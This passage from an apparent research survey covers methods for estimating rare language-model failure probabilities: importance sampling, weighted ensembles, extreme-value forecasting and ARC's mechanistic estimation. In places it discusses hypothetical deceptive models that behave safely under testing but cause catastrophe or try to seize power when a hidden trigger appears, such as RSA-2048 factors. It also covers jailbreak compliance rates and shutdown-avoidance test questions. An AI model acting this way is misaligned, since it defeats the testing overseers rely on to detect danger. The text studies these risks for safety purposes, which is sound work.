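To compare methods, researchers have to decide how bad it is to estimate a probability ten times too low compared with ten times too high. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln r − 1

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. Squaring the error in orders of magnitude instead gives a loss of 1 in both cases.

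The choice can reverse the ranking of two methods. For example, suppose one method always gives an estimate ten times too high, while another gives an estimate eight times too high half the time and eight times too low the other half.

| Method | Squared error in orders of magnitude | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always ten times too high | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Eight times too high or too low | 0.82 | 3.06 |

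Parulekar and Liu saw the same reversal. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while splitting's estimates were centred closer to the true values but more scattered. Splitting had a lower squared logarithmic error for all three models. With a loss they designed and set to penalize overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting was best for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition for the two-layer model. With the Itakura–Saito loss, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting because it rarely gave estimates that were much too low.

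Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which can correct consistent errors such as a tenfold overestimate. They did this partly because the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu object that in practice nobody has the true probabilities needed to fit such a formula. They found that, without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens and returned zero. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' rankings.

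Underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates in safety work, so a penalty that favours overestimates may be reasonable. The choice of penalty matters because none of these methods is very precise. The spread of their errors across tokens was 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4 to more than 1,000.

The reference values are also uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of about 48%. This is small compared with the errors of the methods, but it makes comparisons on the rarest tokens less reliable. The tests used inputs whose tokens were independent of one another, unlike those in any real prompt. Parulekar and Liu note that nobody has tested whether the results hold for large models.

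### How often one input causes a failure

For a fixed input, the failure probability is the total probability of all outputs y that break the requirement. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of just ten tokens, so nobody can add up their probabilities one by one.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses path sampling, a technique from statistical physics, to study how often a small language model produces text that is very hard to read. The model comes from the TinyStories family, which writes children's stories. The paper measures difficulty with a standard readability index based on word and sentence length.

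Their method starts with one completed story, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. In the long run, this samples stories from the distribution

p_λ(y) = e^(−λφ(y)) p(y) / Z(λ)

where φ(y) is the readability index, p(y) is the model's own probability for the story, and λ controls the strength of the preference. A negative λ favours difficult stories. Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since Z(λ) is unknown, the researchers sampled at many values of λ and solved a set of equations for all the Z values together. They then used importance weights to recover the model's original distribution.

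They compared the result with 4.2 million stories sampled directly, using about 400 million tokens for each approach. Path sampling reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling. Its 96% confidence intervals in the tails were also much narrower relative to the estimates. They computed these intervals by resampling whole independent chains, because successive stories in a chain resemble each other.

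The intervals don't capture every source of error. When the researchers doubled the number of steps, some estimates in the tails changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. Direct sampling can confirm them only where it has enough samples, so the rarest part of the curve remains unchecked.

Yang and colleagues later tested path sampling by estimating the known probability that a given word appears in the output. The method was accurate for moderately common words but produced no hits for words with probabilities below about one in 100,000. Dorman and colleagues stress that it needs a score that rises smoothly on the way to the event. Readability provides such a score, but there may not be one for the appearance of a particular word.

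**Weighted ensembles.** Liu and colleagues also sample every token from the original model, but they choose along the way which unfinished outputs to continue more times. They start N outputs, each with a weight of 1/N. At regular checkpoints, they sort the unfinished outputs into bins and adjust each bin to hold about the same number of outputs, while keeping its total weight the same. If 10 of 1,000 outputs land in an unusual bin with a total weight of 0.01, the method might replace them with 100 copies, each with a weight of 0.0001. The model then continues each copy separately. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the outputs that failed.

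This estimate is correct on average for any choice of bins. The choice affects only how much the estimate varies, so the method is a fairly clean test of how much a model's internals help. Liu and colleagues compared several choices on a TinyStories model, counting a toxic story as a failure. For one prompt, direct sampling gave an estimated failure probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, about one in 80,000. In the table, the gain is the number of samples direct sampling needs divided by the number this method needs.

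| How the method chose bins | Gain |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 |
| By the toxicity score of the unfinished story | 0.38 |
| By activations at first, then by toxicity score | 2.16 |

The toxicity score made the method worse than direct sampling, probably because the first few words of a story are a poor predictor of whether it will turn toxic. Activations appear to contain earlier signs of toxicity. The researchers grouped similar activations automatically, so they didn't need a probe or a named feature. However, the gain of 2.16 is one of their best results, and another choice of layer gave a gain of only 1.01.

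Even in the best case, the standard deviation between runs of 14,336 samples each was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability being estimated. The average over 40 runs was within 4.2% of the reference value, but this agreement is partly luck, because the reference itself has a standard error of about 28%. It comes from 1,048,576 direct samples, only 13 of which were toxic stories.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model trained to refuse harmful requests, complied with prompts designed to get around its refusals. They used 1,024 samples per run and checked the results against 10,000 direct samples. For one prompt with a reference probability of 2.59%, the method gave 2.23% with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. Direct sampling with the same number of samples would have a standard deviation of about 0.50 points, so the method was no more precise.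 For a rarer failure, with a reference probability of 0.25%, the method's standard deviation was 0.07 points, compared with about 0.16 for direct sampling. The method's figures come from only five runs each.

**Sampling from an altered model.** Importance sampling can also use a second version of the model in which the failure is more common. Researchers sample outputs from the altered version and give each one the weight

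w(y) = p(y) / q(y) = Π p(next token | text so far) / q(next token | text so far)

where p comes from the original model and q from the altered one. Because the weight is a product over all tokens, small differences add up quickly. If the two models differ by 10% in the same direction at each of 50 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of 117. The altered model therefore has to make failures more common while otherwise staying close to the original.

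*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) targets rare failures by changing the model's activations, and estimates probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Sampling 500 outputs directly would find such a failure only about 5% of the time. Yang and colleagues put the method's gain at 10 to 20 times. But in Liu and colleagues' toxic-story test, where failures were rarer, the standard deviation of its estimates was 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, somewhat higher than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ expected from direct sampling.

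Yang and colleagues adjust the model's weights instead. Training rewards the altered model for moving towards the event and penalizes it for departing from the original, with a larger penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. They checked the results mostly on events whose probability they could determine precisely, such as a particular word appearing in a text. For each sampled text, they added up the probabilities the model gave the word at every position where it had not already appeared. This provides an estimate even from texts that never contain the word, which are the vast majority. For the rarest events on GPT-2 Small, it gave reference values with a standard error of about 0.7%, much more accurate than counting the texts that contain the word.

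The next table shows how many samples each approach needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The first three events are in 10-token texts, and the last row is an average over ten events in 50-token texts.

| Event (GPT-2 Small) | Probability | Direct samples | Altered-model samples | Gain, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in this order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
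| "the", "was", "connect", in this order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |
| One rare word | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |

The last column compares the total compute each method uses, including training the altered model. For the most common event, the method uses about 59 times as much compute as direct sampling, so it only makes sense for rare failures. The gain was also smaller when the words could appear in any order, because the altered model then has to cover several ways for the event to happen.

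With only 128 samples per estimate after training, 95% of the estimates for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, on average across 60 events. This is a strong result at such low probabilities. But a word is an unusually convenient event, because the researchers can train the altered model directly on the word's probability. For an agent that deletes important data, they would need a substitute, such as the probability of issuing any delete command. If the substitute doesn't cover some of the ways the agent can destroy data, the estimate will miss them too.

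Liu and colleagues demonstrated this kind of error by changing the definition of a failure after sampling. Two methods that sample from an altered distribution had estimated the original probability of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to within 8%. The researchers then lowered the toxicity threshold so that milder stories also counted as failures, which raised the reference probability to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. With the same samples, both methods gave estimates about 60% too low because they had rarely sampled the milder stories. The best weighted ensembles were within about 2% because they had kept sampling from the original model.

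Another approach, used in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, is to blend the original model with an altered one in different proportions, measure the failure rate at blends where failures are common, and extrapolate back to the original model. The logarithm of the failure rate changed roughly linearly with the blending proportion when the rate was below 50%. This method avoids importance weights, but according to the write-up, the trend is empirical and may break in other settings. A break near the original model would go undetected because failures there are too rare to measure.

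### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Both sources of chance are present when a model is in use, because users send different inputs and the model answers each one partly at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast what happens as the number of queries grows from a small evaluation to a large deployment.

The estimate starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output for that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 even if the model refused every time someone tried it. Among 10,000 queries like this, the probability of at least one failure is about 63%.

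A larger deployment is also likely to include queries that are more effective than any in the evaluation. To predict how effective, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

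ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that about one query in n exceeds:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p shrinks by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), about 0.2%, for one query in 10,000 and 10^(−1.78), about 1.7%, for one in 100,000.

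Jones and colleagues tested the method with queries that ask for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 substances, they had a language model generate 100,000 queries. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with measurements on much larger sets. In most tests, the "behaviour" was one specific answer or keyword, because its probability can be read from the model without sampling. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

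| Quantity forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an average error of 1.7 means a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of forecasts for the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method depends on only ten queries, so an unusual evaluation set can shift the line a lot.

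The extreme-value forecasts for the highest elicitation probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Overestimating is the safer error, but a developer who relies on a single forecast still has about a one-in-three chance of underestimating the risk.

In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers for each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the answers contained a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because the probabilities were much higher, since 100 answers can't measure a probability far below 1%. The researchers also tested how system prompts affected a model's choices in multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error for the highest probability was 0.06 orders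 of magnitude over all questions, but 0.19 for questions where no system prompt in the evaluation had made the unwanted choice more likely than not. The second figure is more relevant to developers because those are the cases they need to forecast.

The deployments in these tests had at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation. Extending the line from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. Jones and colleagues also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution. Real users may change their queries after seeing which ones the model refuses, and the line fitted to the earlier queries would then no longer apply.

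## Estimating failure probability from the weights

Even sampling methods that choose inputs cleverly rely on running the network to find failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate the failure probability from the network's weights instead. It calls the result a mechanistic estimate, meaning one derived from how the network works, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

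ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe detector, a program that checks a model's outputs and flags one only if it meets three conditions. The conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million, so all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Running the model until an output is flagged would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the conditions can instead estimate the probability of each one separately and multiply the results, which takes roughly a million runs per condition.

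Three million runs is a bare minimum, because a million runs can easily miss a one-in-a-million condition. With 100 million runs per condition, the product would have a standard error of about 17%. Direct sampling would still need over three billion times as many runs.

As in BMW's calculation for three sensors, this shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. Suppose that when the first condition holds, the second and third each have a 50% chance of holding too. The true probability is then 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is too low by a factor of 250 billion. BMW's engineers could look for such correlations only in test data, whereas ARC hopes to find them in the weights.

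Even a rough estimate could distinguish a deceptive model from a safe one. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a model that pretends to be safe during testing but would deliberately cause a catastrophe if it got the chance. A safe model could take the same action only by accident, which is far less likely.

### The presumption of independence

ARC starts by treating quantities as independent unless there is a known reason they are not. In 2022, Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed turning this rule, called the presumption of independence, into a formal method. Mathematicians have long used it informally to predict answers they can't yet prove.

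For example, suppose someone wants to know how often a number n near a million and the number n + 2 are both prime. About 1 in 13.8 numbers of this size is prime, so presuming independence gives 1 in 13.8², or about 1 in 191. But if n is prime, it is odd, so n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Nor is n divisible by 3, which raises the chance that n + 2 is divisible by 3 from a third to a half. Together, these two corrections give about 1 in 127. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes bring the estimate to about 1 in 145, close to the actual count. Each correction accounts for a link between the two events, and none requires counting pairs of primes.

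ARC conjectures that such reasons always exist: if a simple estimate is wrong by more than chance would explain, some structure is responsible, and a description of that structure will correct the estimate. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC until January 2025, calls this "no-coincidence principle" the cornerstone of ARC's work. He finds it dubious but at least somewhat plausible for mathematics, and has stronger doubts about applying it to neural networks.

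### Cumulant propagation through one small layer

To apply the presumption to a network, ARC describes the activations in each layer with cumulants, numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure how lopsided the distribution is. In a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third order up are zero. If two groups of variables are independent, any cumulant that combines them is also zero, so leaving out such a cumulant means presuming there is no link of that kind.

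Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the inputs and uses the weights to work out those of each layer in turn. Take an invented network with two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1):

h₁ = ReLU(x₁)

h₂ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an output y above 3 is a failure. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the cumulants of the weighted sums inside the two ReLUs. Both sums have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is 0.6 because they share x₁.
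2. Pass them through the ReLUs. Each unit now has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. To get the covariance, the method approximates the ReLU with a series of polynomials, called a Hermite expansion. The first two terms give 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.159 × 0.6²/2 = 0.179, and the exact value is 0.180.
3. Add the two units. The output has mean 0.798 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.180, or about 1.04.
4. Calculate how often an output with these cumulants is above 3.

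If y followed a normal distribution, the answer would be 1.5%. The true probability is 4.7%. The normal estimate is too low because the ReLUs cut off low values but not high ones, which gives y a longer upper tail. The third-order cumulant of y, κ₃ = 1.66, captures this. With σ for the standard deviation of y and t = (3 − 0.798)/σ, the corrected estimate is

P(y > 3) ≈ Q(t) + (κ₃ / 6σ³) × (t² − 1) × φ(t)

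where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and φ(t) is its density at t.

| Cumulants included | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 0.4% |
| Covariance as well | 1.5% |
| Third-order cumulant as well | 5.2% |
| True probability | 4.7% |

None of these estimates requires running the network on an input. But the number of cumulants grows quickly with the order. A layer of 256 units has 256 means, a covariance table with 65,536 entries and a third-order table with about 16.8 million. The method therefore has to leave out cumulants above some order, and its accuracy depends on how much they would change the estimate.

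### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges a mechanistic estimate by comparing it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If the network's output has variance V, the average of N random runs has a mean squared error of V/N. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well. For every network design there should be an estimation algorithm G, and for every setting of the weights θ an explanation π that is not much longer than the list of weights, such that for every N:

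- G takes about as long as N runs of the network or less.
- The mean squared error of G is at most that of N random samples.
- G is mechanistic.

The second requirement, written out, is

average over c of [ G(θ, π, c, N) − mean over x of M(c, x) ]² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of [ variance over x of M(c, x) ]

Here M(c, x) is the network's output on an input with two parts, c and x. The context c is chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. Without c, the explanation could just be the right answer. A short explanation can't list the answers for every possible context, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

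ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and G runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic method would estimate it at 100/2ⁿ, because the runs are evidence only about those 100 inputs, and the estimate for the rest stays at 0. This is sensible for a model that may behave well only when someone is testing it. If the network really does output 1 on every input, ARC expects that there is a short explanation of why, and G needs that explanation before it can estimate 1.

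Another example shows why ARC thinks such a method can keep up with sampling. A logic circuit takes 100 bits as input, and presuming independence suggests that it outputs 1 half the time. The true rate is 49%, which takes about 10,000 random samples to detect. Different parts of the circuit may reuse the same input bits, in which case the explanation can include this and correct the estimate. Or it may be that only the first ten bits matter and, by chance, 49% of their 1,024 settings produce a 1. The explanation then only has to specify those ten bits, and G can check all 1,024 settings. If G has time for only 512, it does slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC aims to match sampling in general and not to beat it every time.

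People don't have to understand the explanation, because only the estimation algorithm needs to read it. ARC expects it to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible. By contrast, engineers have to interpret SEDE's rules or attribution graphs before they can count anything.

The principle requires very little for rare failures. If a failure has a small probability p, the variance is about p, so the principle allows a squared error of about p/N. An algorithm that always outputs zero has a squared error of p², which is within this limit whenever p is below about 1/N. ARC is also relying on the hope that a mechanistic method good enough to match sampling on every network will do much better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure.

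### The 2026 result for wide random networks

ARC has shown that a mechanistic method can beat sampling in one setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with random weights. The task is to estimate each output's average over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

For a network with n units per layer, one run takes about n² operations per layer, so N samples take time proportional to n²N. The basic version of cumulant propagation takes the same time to reach the same accuracy. A faster version stores the largest table of cumulants in compressed form and takes time proportional to nN, if N is at least about n². The researchers proved this for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and tested the method on ReLU networks. As they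 predicted, the error at large widths fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where K is the highest order of cumulant they tracked.

Width helps because each unit in a wide random network adds up many weakly related numbers, which makes the sum nearly normal. The covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√n at width n, or 1/16 at width 256, so the later terms of the Hermite expansion soon become negligible. A unit's covariance with itself does not shrink this way, so Wu and colleagues separately handle terms in which a unit appears more than once, much as the small example used the exact variance of 0.341. When they removed this refinement and a related one, the error stopped falling as width increased.

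In networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it for hardware.

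To test rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding the threshold. They used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, tracked cumulants up to the third order, and limited each method to about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, direct sampling is worse than always guessing zero for any probability below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around two in a million. Sampling would need about 6.3 million runs for the same precision, over 1,000 times as many. Cumulant propagation remained more accurate than sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below the 1-in-5,695 limit.

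### Why trained networks are harder

The result covers only randomly initialised networks, which have not learned to do anything, and the "failure" in the test is just a large number. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights and the next task is to update the estimate after each step of training.

Training can create dependencies between units that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose three units each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third always equals the product of the first two. Every mean is zero and no two units are correlated, so a method that uses only first- and second-order cumulants estimates a 1/8 probability that all three output +1, when the true probability is 1/4. If there were 20 such units, with the last equal to the product of the other 19, no cumulant below the 20th order would show the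 dependency. A full table of 20th-order cumulants for 256 units would have about 10⁴⁸ entries.

ARC therefore expects the estimation algorithm to need advice about which high-order cumulants to track. The right ones are hard to find when failures are rare. In the tail-risk post, ARC considered describing each layer with independent features, similar to the sparse features that researchers use to trace language models. A feature for "lethality" might largely determine the probability of a catastrophe but be almost useless for describing activations on ordinary inputs. A method that learns features by fitting typical activations would probably leave it out.

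A mechanistic estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it can replace sampled errors in training a network. Wu and colleagues tested this in one small experiment, training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

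Depth is also a problem for untrained networks with random weights. In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these methods. ARC acknowledged in its announcement that its own methods break down as depth grows, and that estimating the behaviour of trained networks is hard even when they are tiny. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and AIcrowd listed $100,000 in prizes.

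The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the second phase, which closed on 17 October, used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on depth divided by width. This ratio was 1/8 in the first phase, and 1/64 in both the second phase and their own four-layer networks. Simple versions of the method did indeed struggle in the first phase. One that tracked all means and covariances was 340 times worse than sampling with the same budget, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a digest of participants' findings.

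### Compact proofs

Compact proofs also use a network's weights, but they give a guaranteed bound. Jason Gross and colleagues introduced them in 2024, using small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. The researchers worked out how the models do this and used this understanding to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy, and therefore an upper bound on its failure probability, for the input distribution they assumed.

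Running a model on every possible list would also prove its accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. An explanation makes a shorter proof possible because one argument can cover many lists at once. Gross and colleagues found that explanations that matched the model more closely gave tighter bounds on accuracy. For a given model, shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds.

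The bounds also loosen as models grow, because every explanation leaves out some small, apparently random parts of the weights, and a proof has to assume their worst case. Suppose an explanation leaves an error of 0.01, of unknown sign, in each of 256 terms. A proof has to allow for a total error of 2.56. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 0.16. With more units and layers, the gap between the worst case and the typical case widens, until the proved bound is too loose to be useful.

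A mechanistic estimate relies on the assumption that such errors cancel. It can therefore remain informative for larger networks, but it may be wrong if training has aligned the errors. The theorem of Wu and colleagues limits only the average error over many random networks, so the error for a particular network could be larger. An engineer who needs a guaranteed limit therefore still needs a proof.

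### Correlations in the world

When Matolcsi left ARC, he was very sceptical that its plan would work. One of his objections is that analysing the weights may not reveal correlations in the inputs, because these depend on the people who write the prompts. Suppose we learn from the weights that a model fails when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If we presume the properties are independent, the failure probability is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones. If the three properties always occurred together, the probability would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times as high.

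ARC answered at the time that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, this should be represented somewhere in its weights. Matolcsi thinks this standard is reasonable for catching a model that plans to cause harm, since such a plan depends on the model's knowledge. He doubts that it helps with ordinary failures, because a model probably hasn't learned how often users will trigger its mistakes. An engineer needs that frequency to estimate the probability of failure in use.

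In 2026, ARC researcher Mike Winer instead proposed learning about the inputs from data while still analysing the model mechanistically. Training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world's inputs in that way, apart from deliberate data poisoning. Sampling is therefore acceptable for studying the inputs, though not the model.

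Estimating failure probability from the weights can use data more efficiently than running the model on each recorded input. Suppose a model fails when a measurement exceeds 3, and engineers know that the measurement has a normal distribution with variance 1 but don't know its mean, which is actually 0. The true failure probability is 0.135%. If they have 10,000 recorded values and count how many exceed 3, their estimate has a standard error of 27% of the true probability. If they instead use all the values to estimate the mean and then calculate the probability of exceeding 3, the standard error falls to about 3%.

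However, the gain depends on knowing the shape of the distribution. If the real measurements have a heavier tail than a normal distribution, the calculation will be wrong no matter how many values the engineers collect. Matolcsi's prompts raise the same problem, because two examples of each property provide very little information about how often all three occur together. Winer acknowledges that ARC has spent very little time on real data, but thinks the problem now consists of well-defined technical questions.

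### Which facts need an explanation

Language models also learn facts that have no explanation inside the network. A model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the words often appeared together in its training data. Matolcsi accepted that an explanation can treat this as a brute fact. But if it can also treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, the explanation will not expose a model that behaves well only to avoid detection. He saw no clear way to decide which facts can be left unexplained, and thought ARC's project was most likely to fail on this problem. An ARC researcher who replied to him conceded that no realistic application can avoid the question.

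In a 2026 reply, ARC says it now accepts unexplained facts only about data from an unknown source, and aims to explain everything that a network computes. For example, it should be possible to calculate, more accurately than by playing out games, how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen. Where facts about the data are needed, ARC prefers ones that take little to describe, such as "Obama follows Barack", over a claim such as "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

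The reply makes the goal clearer but, as ARC admits, more ambitious. In 2025, ARC still expected to use limited resources to explain the parts of a model that mattered most for safety. Matolcsi objected that nobody knew how to choose those parts. ARC now avoids the choice by aiming for a single explanation, roughly as large as the model, that covers all the structure the model has learned.

### Triggers that no test distribution contains

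Some triggers are so unlikely under any test distribution that even a perfect estimate would not reveal the danger. Matolcsi describes Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, and then tries to seize power. The model can easily check the factors by multiplying them. But a random string of digits has less than a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of matching one of them, so the trigger adds practically nothing to the estimated failure probability. Training the model to reduce the estimate would not remove the behaviour, because larger errors would obscure such a small contribution.

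The tiny estimate would be correct for the test inputs but would become badly wrong once somebody published the factors, because the operational profile would change. This is harder to deal with than Hilton's example of a model that waits for the year 2032, since testers can easily include dates in the inputs they consider. Matolcsi writes that ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need a more sophisticated method, but that he knows of no proposed solution.

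A possible alternative is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would raise an alarm when a model produces a good-looking output for an unusual reason, without anyone having to predict the trigger. Winer writes that he can't begin to say how it would work, and that ARC has mostly set the idea aside while trying to explain why models perform well.

### Open-ended text

Matolcsi's most serious doubt is whether anyone can estimate low probabilities for open-ended text. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words that end with a death threat. A huge number of different stories could lead to that ending, and he doesn't see how an algorithm could add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web while it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

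ARC has usually replied that its estimates don't have to be accurate in absolute terms, only as good as what the model "knows". Matolcsi spent a year at ARC and still could not explain what this means for such a question. The matching sampling principle gives a more definite standard, but it is easy to meet in this example, because an estimate of zero is good enough if the threat is rarer than one in N.

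When Matolcsi wrote, ARC's methods for rare outputs had performed worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiments. The 2026 result has since shown that a mechanistic method can estimate some rare events with much less compute than random sampling. But this result does little to answer the objection, because adding up the effects of random weights is very different from adding up all the stories a language model might write.

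### Tracking structure during training

ARC's 2026 plan is to build the explanation during training. As Winer describes it, software would detect new structure in the network's weights and turn it into advice for the estimation algorithm. The algorithm would combine this advice with a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate, even if no test had produced such a failure.

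Winer's reason for watching the training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless, but someone who had followed the training could still have recorded each piece of structure as it appeared. ARC's version of the matching sampling principle for training requires that finding the explanation take no more than about as much computation as the training itself, so the two together would take at most about twice the computation of training alone.

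Nobody yet knows what form the advice should take. Winer's best guess is some kind of compressed description of the network. AlphaZero, for example, is a game-playing network that learned without any human games. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed fully determine its weights, so a short program can describe the whole network, but running that program means repeating the training. ARC is therefore considering a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before. Winer says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag".

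### The odds of success

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he divides the plan into two bets. The first is that everything a network computes has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives this less than even odds, but the history of mathematics gives him some encouragement. People who discovered a surprising pattern by hand have usually been able to explain it by hand too.

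Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained networks automatically, handling real-world data and answering questions that sampling can't. Matolcsi reports that ARC's researchers usually gave odds of 10% to 20%, and his own estimate is much lower. Christiano thinks the work is worthwhile even at 10%, because success would greatly reduce the risk that AI systems escape human control. He also expects that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

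## What safety standards require and how small a probability evidence can support

Mechanistic estimates do not yet work for trained networks of useful size. A company that wants approval for a car, an aircraft or a medical device containing a network therefore has to rely on tests, evidence about the design, and monitoring during use. Standards and regulators set out what this evidence must cover. Several call for a failure probability and several call for explanations, but they rarely connect the two.

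### Road vehicles

Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer decides how much residual risk is acceptable and shows that the vehicle stays within that limit. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the principles manufacturers use for this decision. One is that the automated function must be at least as safe as a competent driver or the system it replaces. The manufacturer turns the chosen principle into validation targets, measurable goals for testing in simulation, on test tracks and on roads.

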